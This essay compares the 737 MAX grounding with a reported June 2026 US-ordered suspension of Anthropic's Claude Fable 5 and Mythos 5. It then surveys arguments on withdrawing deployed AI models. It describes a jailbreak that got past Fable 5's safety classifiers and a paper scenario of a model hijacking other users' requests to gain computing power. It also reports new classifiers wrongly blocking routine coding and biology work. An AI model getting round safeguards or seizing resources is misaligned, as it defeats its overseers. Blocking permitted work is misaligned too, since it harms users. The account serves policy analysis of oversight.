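# The 737 MAX grounding and whether a deployed AI model could be grounded

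## How the 737 MAX was grounded, and what withdrawing an AI model means

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle passenger jet that entered airline service in 2017. Two of them crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Within days of the second crash, aviation regulators around the world grounded the type, meaning they ordered every aircraft of that model to stop flying until Boeing had dealt with a stated problem. Air travel continued on other aircraft during the grounding, which lasted 20 months in the United States, longer than any other grounding of a US airliner. A later grounding, in January 2024, covered 171 aircraft of the MAX 9 variant and lasted about three weeks.

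Some AI models are now so widely used that, as with the 737 MAX, a serious fault could come to light after people and companies have built their work around them. Withdrawing a model means ending access for all or most of its users, temporarily or permanently. The closest case so far came in June 2026, when two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, went out of service for 19 days. The MAX grounding lasted far longer and is better documented. The MAX was also a complex product with a software fault, and regulators grounded the aircraft before anyone knew for certain what the fault was.

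### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta at 6:20 a.m. on 29 October 2018 and crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes later, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 and crashed six minutes later, killing all 157 on board. Both aircraft were nearly new.

Investigators traced both accidents to a flight-control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines are larger, heavier and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added MCAS to counter this. According to *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), MCAS is part of a system that improves the aircraft's handling in pitch (nose-up and nose-down movement)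 at certain speeds and angles of attack. The angle of attack is the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. When a sensor indicated that this angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, lowering the nose without any action by the pilots.

On both flights a sensor failed and falsely reported a steep angle. Every MAX had two of these sensors, but Boeing designed MCAS to rely on one. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) called this a breach of both long-standing engineering principle and an FAA requirement. A single nose-down command could last up to ten seconds. The pilots could stop and reverse it with their electric trim switches, but MCAS could start again five seconds later. In its review of the repaired aircraft, the FAA (2022) treated MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands and its degree of control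 over the tail as separate safety issues.

In their final report, the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed both Boeing and the FAA. The summary in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) lists faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

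### From 10 to 18 March 2019

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA sent pilots a warning and a procedure, and the MAX kept flying. It was grounded within three days of the Ethiopian crash.

Ethiopian Airlines grounded its own MAXs on the day of the accident. China was the first government to act, on 11 March. Its regulator gave Chinese airlines until six that evening to stop flying the type, which took 96 aircraft out of service, about a quarter of those Boeing had delivered. Indonesia followed nine hours later. On the same day the FAA told other regulators that the aircraft remained airworthy. Singapore, Australia, India, the United Kingdom and the European Union all banned it on 12 March. The European agency called its ban a precaution. It had no direct access to the investigation, but it saw similarities with the Lion Air data, and two fatal accidents in under six months were very unusual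 for such a new aircraft. Canada's transport minister closed Canadian airspace to the MAX on 13 March, a day after saying he would happily board one himself.

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on Wednesday 13 March, a few hours after Canada and after 51 other regulators had done so. On Tuesday, the trade publication AIN reported, the FAA had still found "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for a grounding. Lawmakers had spent two days calling for one. President Trump announced the order at about 2:30 p.m. Boeing's chief executive had earlier assured him that the MAX was safe. The company now recommended suspending the entire fleet, but said it still had full confidence in the aircraft.

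In the meantime, wreckage from the Ethiopian site had shown how the aircraft was configured just after take-off, and newly refined satellite data had shown the path it had flown. Both were similar enough to the Lion Air accident for the FAA to suspect a shared cause. The agency had not confirmed one when it grounded the fleet "pending further investigation". Japan, Russia and several other countries issued their own bans over the following days, and by 18 March every MAX that Boeing had delivered to an airline was on the ground.

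### What the US order required

The FAA's two-page emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), barred US airlines from operating the MAX anywhere and barred everyone from operating it in US territory. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their "soonest planned landing" but could not take off again. About 30 MAXs were in US airspace at the time. The last one carrying passengers, a Southwest flight from Oakland, landed in Newark at about seven that evening, according to Dobush (2019), in *How U.S. Airlines Are Reacting to the Grounding*. Some of the European bans took effect while flights were in the air, and two Turkish Airlines jets bound for Britain turned round and flew home.

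Under the FAA's order, airlines could still apply for permits to fly empty aircraft to a storage or maintenance base, and Boeing could fly test aircraft to certify a changed design. The FAA issued the order under emergency powers that Congress had given it long before, and the order stayed in force until the FAA rescinded it. Airlines that disobeyed could lose their operating certificates, pilots could lose their licences, and small firms and individuals could be fined up to $13,333 for each flight. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

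A week later, the FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) reported 387 737 MAX aircraft worldwide with 59 operators, including 74 aircraft on the US register. The fleet had been making about 8,600 flights a week.

### How airlines kept flying

That was a small part of the industry, because the MAX was new and no large airline yet depended on it. According to Bloomberg's *American Air, Southwest Rush to Fill Gaps as 737 Max Parked* (2019), the MAX made up about 3% of the main fleet at the three US carriers that flew it, and serious disruption was likely only in places such as Miami, where American Airlines had concentrated its first deliveries.

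The gap then widened because Boeing also stopped deliveries, and airlines had planned their 2019 timetables around aircraft that never came. Dobush collected the US carriers' own figures for March, and Air Canada's *Revised schedule provides customers certainty when booking and travelling* (2019) gives the Canadian figure. The later figures come from Southwest Airlines (2020), Michigan Public (2019) and the trade site ch-aviation.

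| Airline | MAXs parked in March 2019 | Their share of the airline's flying | The gap later in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest | 34 | under 5% of 4,000 daily flights | 75 aircraft: 34 parked and 41 undelivered |
| American | 24 | 85 of 6,700 daily flights | about 115 flights a day |
| United | 14 | 40 of 4,800 daily flights | about 94 flights a day in October |
| Air Canada | 24 | 6% of all flying | 36 aircraft, almost a quarter of its single-aisle capacity |

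Southwest, the largest US operator of the type, was hit hardest in the first three weeks. One of its jets may fly six legs a day through six cities, so each parked aircraft left about 1,000 passengers without a seat. WBGO's *A Whole Lot Of Improv* (2019) describes how the planners responded. By luck, the published timetable was about to run out, and they issued a new one from 8 April with fewer flights. They looked for pairs of cities with many flights a day, dropped the flight that usually carried the fewest people, and used the freed aircraft to fill gaps elsewhere. Passengers, who had often learned of a cancellation only a few hours before departure, now had enough notice to rebook. Southwest cancelled about 10,000 flights in the process, but by late June its home airport in Dallas was running more or less normally.

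For the rest of the year Southwest kept old aircraft flying longer than planned. It retired six in 2019 instead of the planned 18, and it postponed seven of the retirements specifically to cover the gap. It also closed its operation at Newark. Capacity fell by 1.6% over the year instead of growing by nearly 5% as planned, so Southwest flew between 6 and 7% less than it had intended.

Air Canada had no earlier 737s to use instead, so it turned to other companies for aircraft. It extended the leases on three Airbus A320s and three Embraer 190s that were about to leave its fleet, and hurried six A321s from the Icelandic airline WOW into service. It also paid Qatar Airways to fly from Montreal to Barcelona and Paris, and Omni Air to fly from Vancouver to Hawaii, with their own aircraft. Lufthansa took over the Montreal–Frankfurt flight for May. By late April, Air Canada had kept 96% of its planned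 flying (Air Canada, 2019). It suspended some routes for the season, and passengers from Halifax and St. John's to London had to go through Toronto or Montreal. Anyone whose flight had changed could rebook without a fee or ask for a refund.

At American Airlines, the remaining aircraft flew fuller. The airline cancelled about 10,000 flights in the last quarter of 2019 alone (American Airlines, 2020). Yet its annual statistics show that it carried 5.6% more passengers than in 2018, on 1.1% more capacity, as the share of seat-miles sold rose from 82.0% to 84.6%. Empty seats are one kind of headroom, which is the extra load that the remaining aircraft can take on at once, as a share of what they already carry. With 82% of its seats full, an airline could in theory carry 22% more people without adding a flight. In practice it can add far fewer, since the empty seats are mostly on the wrong routes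 at the wrong hours, but the MAX's share of the traffic was small enough that carrying a few percent more people on other aircraft could make up for much of it.

Demand for used aircraft pushed up their price. The monthly rent for a ten-year-old 737 of the previous generation rose from about $230,000 in January 2019 to $300,000 by September. United bought 19 used 737s.

Airlines could hardly turn to Airbus, the only other large manufacturer of such jets, for new aircraft. At the end of June 2019 Airbus had unfilled orders for 7,276 jets, or 9.1 years of production at the 2018 rate, according to Forecast International's *Airbus wins orders race at 53rd Paris Air Show* (2019). By early 2020 the A320 family, the MAX's direct competitor, had no free delivery slots before 2024, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *With the 737 Max Grounded, Airbus Can't Build Planes Fast Enough*. Ryanair, one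 of Boeing's biggest customers, found the wait unacceptable. Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, told HMG Aerospace that the supply chain kept the company from building faster, and the two manufacturers' suppliers overlapped too little for Boeing's slowdown to help.

The delivery figures also show that relief in 2019 came almost entirely from aircraft that already existed. Boeing delivered 380 commercial aircraft that year, 426 fewer than the year before (Boeing, 2020). Airbus delivered 483 more than Boeing, or about 863, up from roughly 800 in 2018. Airbus's increase of some 60 aircraft was about a seventh of Boeing's decrease, and most of those aircraft presumably went to airlines that had been waiting for years.

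It is hard to tell how long airlines could have managed without the MAX, because the pandemic emptied aircraft of every type in the spring of 2020. Airlines parked far more jets than the grounding had taken from them, so the missing MAXs no longer left passengers without seats. As late as January 2020, Southwest described demand as healthy, expected to fly 1.5 to 2.5% less in the first quarter than a year earlier, and had taken the MAX out of its timetable until June. The grounding therefore tested the airlines' substitutes for the MAX during about 12 of its 20 months. Without the pandemic, the summer of 2020 would probably have been harder than the one before, since Southwest alone had been counting on another 38 MAXs that year. Boeing (2021) blamed both the pandemic and the grounding for its 2020 results, and traffic figures from that year cannot separate their effects.

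The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, on condition that airlines made specified repairs and trained their pilots on MCAS, including in simulators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*. The Brazilian airline Gol flew the first passengers on 9 December, and American followed at the end of the month. Fortune (2020) reported that the US airlines would let nervous customers change to another flight.

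### What it cost

Boeing bore most of the cost. It lost $636 million in 2019, after a profit of $10.5 billion in 2018. By January 2020 it estimated its extra costs at $18.6 billion, according to CBS News' *Boeing posts first annual loss since 1997 as 737 Max costs rise*. FlightGlobal reports that this included $8.3 billion in concessions to customers and $6.3 billion in higher production costs. The remaining $4 billion or so came from halting the production line and restarting it slowly. By November 2020 banks estimated the direct costs at about $20 billion and lost sales at more than $60 billion. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had hidden information from safety regulators.

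The airlines' losses were smaller, and Boeing covered part of them. Southwest estimated that the grounding reduced its 2019 operating income by $828 million, though it still earned $2.3 billion that year. American lost at least $540 million before tax (Schlangenstein, 2020, *American Settles With Boeing for Massive Income Hit From the 737 Max*). In June 2019 an airline analyst had suggested that losses for all carriers in the Americas might reach a billion dollars, but these two alone lost more than that. Both reached confidential settlements with Boeing. Passengers also faced longer journeys and higher fares. Southwest attributed about one percentage point of its 3.7% rise in revenue per seat-mile to the missing capacity.

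### Three conditions

Three things made a grounding on this scale bearable, and the comparison with AI depends on whether a model withdrawal would have them too.

Other aircraft could take most of the passengers, and they didn't have the fault, since even the previous generation of 737 has no MCAS. This depended heavily on timing, because Boeing still had more than 4,600 unfilled orders for the MAX when the fleet was grounded. If the fault had come to light after Boeing had filled most of them, the spare seats and postponed aircraft retirements of 2019 would have covered much less of the gap. The scope of the grounding order mattered just as much, because Southwest flew only 737s and a fault common to all of them would have shut it down.

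The FAA had the authority to ground the 737 MAX in an afternoon, without a court's approval or Boeing's consent, and it knew who all the operators were. Other countries did not have to wait for the FAA, because each could close its own airspace to the aircraft. The FAA did not use its power quickly, and most of the world had already closed its airspace to the MAX by the time it acted. Political pressure clearly played some part on the final day.

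Airlines could stop flying the 737 MAX within hours, because flights are short and the order let those already in the air finish. Passengers whose flights were cancelled took another flight, went by a longer route or got a refund. The grounding still disrupted airlines' schedules. An Air Canada executive spoke of a "domino effect" from removing 6% of the airline's flying, and Southwest needed weeks to rebuild its timetable. But the cancellations can have put very few passengers in real danger.

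### What withdrawing an AI model would involve

A trained AI model is a large file of weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run it. Most people use hosted models, which run on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Users send requests over the internet and receive answers, but the file never leaves the data centre. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the file and run it on their own machines.

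Most users reach a model through a chat application, a coding tool or their employer's software, which sends requests to the model by name. An agent is software that sends such requests repeatedly and uses the model's output to choose each next step, so it can edit files, run programs or place orders for hours without a person involved. Many of these products have a fallback model that takes over the task when the first choice is unavailable.

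The developer would withdraw a hosted model by changing a setting on its servers so that they refuse requests for that model or send them to another model. Any cloud company that also offers the model would have to do the same. The chips that ran it could then run something else. All this can take minutes, and the developer can undo it almost as fast because the model's file stays in storage. A milder step would be to cut off only certain customers or countries.

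Withdrawing an AI model has no ready-made equivalent of the rule that let aircraft land. A chat reply takes seconds, so the servers could easily finish the ones in progress. But an agent's job may consist of thousands of requests, and if the model is withdrawn between two of them, the job stops partway, perhaps with half of a company's files changed. The developer could allow a grace period, but the suspect model would keep working during it. A fallback model might take over the unfinished job if the software's makers have planned for it.

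The developer of an open-weight model can take down the download page, but anyone who already has the file can go on using it. To withdraw the model fully, somebody would have to find every operator and get each one to stop. Nobody keeps a list of who has downloaded the weights, whereas the FAA could name all 59 MAX operators in a two-page notice.

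## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released an AI model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was better than any before it at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. That skill is as useful to attackers as to defenders, so Anthropic fitted Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and block those that look dangerous. It lifted some of these restrictions for Mythos 5.

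Fable 5 had a fallback model from its first day. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answered it instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Before the launch, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that would unlock a wide range of forbidden tasks. They found none, though Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic warned that it was probably impossible to rule one out for good.

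The US government knew the release was coming. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for federal agencies to vet the most advanced models before release, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic maintained that officials had explicitly approved Fable 5.

### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

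Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, it warned the administration that its researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past the model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also phoned senior officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that one unnamed source told Politico the government had asked for Amazon's opinion of the new model.

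Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at the company, they called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further detail. Anthropic kept them running. On Trump's instructions, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say a letter was on its way. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

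In the letter, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This was an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a named export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. The Commerce Department had used the same tool to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

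Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what such users could do with them, and lawyers soon disputed whether answering a foreigner's question over the internet counts as an export.

Users lost access that night. The software developer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute, and he published the log in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026). The model returned a greeting at 9:57 p.m., but at 9:59 the script received an error message with advice to switch to Opus 4.8. The servers did not pass the request to the older model, so software that called Fable 5 the same way would have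 stopped working unless its developers had prepared for the error.

Just over four and a half hours had passed since the letter arrived. Cutting off Willison's access took at most a minute, so most of that time was presumably spent reading the letter, talking to officials and preparing the shutdown.

### Why a bar on foreigners shut out everyone

The letter left Americans free to use both models. But a "foreign person" included anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, even someone working in California. An internet address can show roughly where a user is, but not their nationality. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company suspended both models for all users because the order applied immediately and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

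Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access. Rozenshtein noted that such controls could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

Anthropic presented the total shutdown as an unavoidable side effect of the order. A US official later gave a different account in Axios's *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), saying that Amodei read the letter, realised that the models would have to go offline and phoned Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal. If that is right, the government used a rule about foreigners to get the full withdrawal it had requested without success, whereas the FAA had grounded the 737 MAX directly.

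### Two accounts of the cause

The best-known version of the government's case came from David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and formerly the administration's lead adviser on AI. In a post on X on 13 June, Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak of the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. He said the government then issued the order "reluctantly" and would lift it once Anthropic had repaired the fault. In his view, a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the opening of the post, in which Sacks says he believes this account to be true after talking to people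 inside and outside government, so it was at least partly second-hand.

In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" and said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the restricted model's full abilities. Another unnamed official complained that Anthropic had released Fable 5 despite knowing a jailbreak was possible.

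Trust between the administration and Anthropic was already low. According to the White House, the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to a Mythos model. In *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had cut off its access without any threat of export controls.

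In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He attributed such assessments to the department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Amazon's warning came on Thursday evening and the letter on Friday afternoon, so any government test of this bypass before the order must have taken less than a day.

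Anthropic responded within hours of the letter in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. According to Anthropic, the bypass was narrow, and the software flaws found through it were minor, already known, and discoverable by other companies' public models without any bypass. Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" on such grounds, and argued that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry.

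Over the next two weeks the company tested this claim on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how one flaw could be exploited, and every model that Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but outside specialists broadly agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

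Anthropic moved users to Opus 4.8 on 12 June. If Anthropic was right, that model could find the same flaws. The older 737s that replaced the MAX, by contrast, had no MCAS.

Both accounts of Friday's calls say that the government asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and that Anthropic did not. They differ on whether Anthropic also refused to repair the model; people close to the company say it did not. During the calls, Amodei argued that the bypass was too narrow to count as a full jailbreak. Officials who thought the bypass was dangerous could easily have taken this as a refusal to fix it, while Anthropic thought it was correcting a misunderstanding. Most of the public information about the calls comes from unnamed people with a side to defend.

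Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the June order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

### From 13 June to 1 July

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend and met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, went through the model's behaviour under stress line by line with government specialists. The National Security Agency, the Treasury and several White House offices joined the technical discussions. The US official who spoke to Axios said that Anthropic arrived hoping to show it had already solved the problem, but that CAISI and the National Security Agency judged its first changes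 inadequate and asked for more.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees or to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the main worry was who could use the model, since the government could check a list of organisations but not millions of individual users.

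Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. DW reported that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, and slightly later for customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

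### What changed when Fable 5 came back

Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, and the blocked requests went to Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with the official's account that CAISI found the first repair inadequate, unless the agency was holding this one model to an unusually high standard.

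The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests, as Anthropic acknowledged on the day it announced the return. Users soon complained that routine programming work was repeatedly switched to the older model. it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* describes a request to scan source code for unused lines that triggered a switch to Opus. Developers working in C, C++ and Rust seemed to be affected most, and ordinary words in a project's files, such as "unsafe" or "hook", could trigger the switch. Some users also reported blocks on basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

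Subscribers were also unhappy that they could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 and would have to pay extra for it after a short period. The extra charge was not a result of the suspension. At launch, Anthropic had already planned to start charging subscribers separately on 23 June because it was unsure whether it had enough computing capacity.

Anthropic continued to change the safeguards, updating the biology classifier in August. By September it was sending blocked biology requests to the newer Claude Opus 5, while blocked requests about offensive hacking techniques still went to Opus 4.8. Its help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, still advised people doing routine security work to expect frequent switches.

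### Beside the 737 MAX

| | Boeing 737 MAX | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in service before the order | About two years | Three days |
| Time to take effect | About four and a half hours in the United States; eight days worldwide | About four and a half hours worldwide |
| Share of users affected | All operators of the type; about 3% of the main fleet at the three US airlines that flew it | All users of the two models; no other Anthropic model |
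| Length | 20 months in the United States | 19 days; about two weeks for the first organisations cleared to use Mythos 5 |
| Who decided | The FAA for the United States, after 51 other regulators had acted | The US Commerce Department; Anthropic extended the cut-off to all users |

In the United States, the suspension and the MAX grounding took effect almost equally fast, if the grounding is timed from Trump's announcement to the last landing. But dozens of regulators had to act before every MAX in the world was grounded, while one letter to one company was enough to remove Fable 5 everywhere.

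Foreign governments had no say in the suspension, which alarmed some politicians in Europe. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that those who control infrastructure can unplug it. This was the first time the US government had used export controls to stop a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Italy had forced ChatGPT offline in 2023, but only within its own borders.

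The suspension was a good test of whether a deployed model could be switched off, but it barely tested the effect of losing a model people depend on, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Anthropic's figure of hundreds of millions of people probably counts those who had access to the model, not those who relied on it. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using it, but they could hardly have rebuilt much of their work around it in that time. According to Forrester's *Total Recall*, most large companies had not yet meaningfully built it into their products, so the loss was unlikely to have hurt them much.

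Customers also still had everything they had used the week before, since Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) measured traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to models from many companies. It counted the text users sent to each company's models in tokens, which are short pieces of words. Anthropic's models received about 4.6 trillion tokens in the week before Fable 5 launched, 5.95 trillion in the launch week and 5.63 trillion in the last week of June, when Fable 5 was still offline. Anthropic lost some market share to competitors as the market grew, but its traffic stayed above the pre-launch level. These figures are only a rough guide because OpenRouter carries just part of Anthropic's business.

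The financial damage also seems to have been small. On 18 June, when no return date was known, a forecaster at the research company FutureSearch expected Anthropic's annualized revenue to reach about $93 billion by May 2027, the same as before the order. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's fastest-growing product, ran on models the order did not affect. The forecaster lowered the estimated chance of a stock-market listing by late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, but Anthropic listed in November 2026.

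A closer equivalent to the Fable 5 suspension would have been grounding the MAX in its first week of service in 2017, when only a few were flying.

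## Three views on whether a model could be withdrawn

The suspension of Fable 5 did not show what would happen if a developer withdrew a model that people had relied on for years. Some researchers think a developer could do this if it had prepared well. Others expect society to become so dependent on AI that nobody would dare to switch it off. A third group, which includes Anthropic's chief executive and many European politicians, worries more about who has the power to switch a model off and what rules they must follow.

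### The case that developers can withdraw a model

At a US Senate hearing in 2023, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Senator Richard Blumenthal and Anthropic's Dario Amodei discussed the need for ways to recall dangerous AI models from the market. That September, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) set out how a developer might do it. The three worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and took much of their method from how cybersecurity teams handle attacks.

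"Deployment Corrections" observes that tests before release will miss some dangers, because users find new ways to get more out of a model and some faults appear only when it interacts with other systems. A developer therefore needs ways to limit a model already in use. The paper calls these deployment corrections and sorts them into five classes.

| Class | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block particular people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list |
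| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of requests, users or applications |
| Limits on abilities | Filter dangerous outputs, shorten the text the model can take in, or restrict what it does without a person |
| Limits on uses | Bar high-stakes applications, or stop the model from using other software such as a web browser |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut its power, destroy it, or keep it offline until independent reviewers approve its return |

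A developer can combine these, and three invented incidents in the paper illustrate the choice. In the mildest, criminals and political groups misuse agents built on a popular model, so the developer caps prompts per hour but exempts customers such as emergency services and energy companies. In another, attackers use a leaked model to break through a second model's filters. The second model's developer considers keeping trusted customers connected, but removes the model for everyone because the attackers could hack those customers' accounts.

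The last incident involves a model that hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power. The company's plan gives the security team the authority to shut the model down, and the head of the team does so while the chief executive is asleep. The company also keeps its older models offline until it knows whether they could do the same. O'Brien and colleagues thus saw early on that a fallback model might contain the same fault.

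Most of the work in their four-stage process comes before anything goes wrong. In the first stage, preparation, the developer lists the main threats, sets thresholds for acting on them and decides who may order a shutdown. It also agrees with its customers, especially those whose work is critical to safety, on fallbacks such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. In the second, monitoring, the developer tests the model repeatedly, checks its inputs and outputs, and collects reports from users. In the third, execution, it restricts the model, alerts the authorities and helps critical customers switch to their fallbacks. In the last, recovery, it repairs the model, has outsiders test it if possible, and decides whether to bring it back.

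The argument that follows from this is roughly:

1. A hosted model runs only on servers that its developer and a few cloud companies control, so they can cut off every user within hours.
2. The developer still has its older models, which can take over much of the work at once, whereas an airline has to find spare aircraft and crews.
3. Many faults do not call for a full withdrawal, because the developer can restrict only the users, abilities or uses that cause the danger.
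4. Customers who cannot tolerate an interruption can arrange a fallback in advance.
5. Therefore a developer can withdraw a widely used hosted model, and with less disruption than grounding a type of aircraft causes.

O'Brien and colleagues did not take the comparison with aircraft this far. They expected a shutdown to break customers' applications and thought it could lead to deaths in some industries. They also recognized that a developer might hesitate for fear of lawsuits or of losing customers to less cautious rivals. Their remedies included refunds, contracts that expressly allow deployment corrections, and a mutual insurance scheme like those of shipowners, in which AI companies would jointly cover part of a member's losses from a required withdrawal. They excluded open-weight models because the plan depends on the developer controlling access.

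Developers were already using some of these measures in 2023. OpenAI had blocked users in Italy and taken down its detector for AI-written text because it was inaccurate. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta had withdrawn its science model Galactica after three days. Planning for serious incidents was less advanced. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) found that the voluntary commitments leading AI companies made in July 2023 had gaps in monitoring and incident response after release.

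By June 2026 Anthropic, the best-documented case, had adopted much of the toolkit, including filters, a fallback model and a list of approved users for Mythos 5. It also monitored Fable 5 for successful jailbreaks and kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate any it found, a policy it admitted hurt it with customers.

The full shutdown was cruder, because no customer kept access, however critical its work. The government's order probably left Anthropic little room for exemptions.

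### The case that nobody would dare to

O'Brien and colleagues expected that as more people used a model, and for more sensitive work, customers and shareholders would increasingly press the developer to keep it running, and regulators might join them. Tay, Galactica and Fable 5 all disappeared before anyone had built much on them. Several later works describe what might happen if dependence kept growing.

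The best-known view comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their institutions through many small steps, without a sudden AI takeover. They find the same danger described in earlier work by Critch and Russell (2023), in which competition pushes institutions to hand control to AI. An automated company works faster and may prefer to deal with other automated companies, so companies that keep people in charge fall behind.

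*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly argues that AI could become as hard to switch off as a power grid, which a country can shut down only by doing itself immense harm. Each step towards this would seem sensible because it saved time or money. Eventually, removing AI from essential infrastructure and markets would risk a collapse, and removing it from the armed forces would endanger the country's security.

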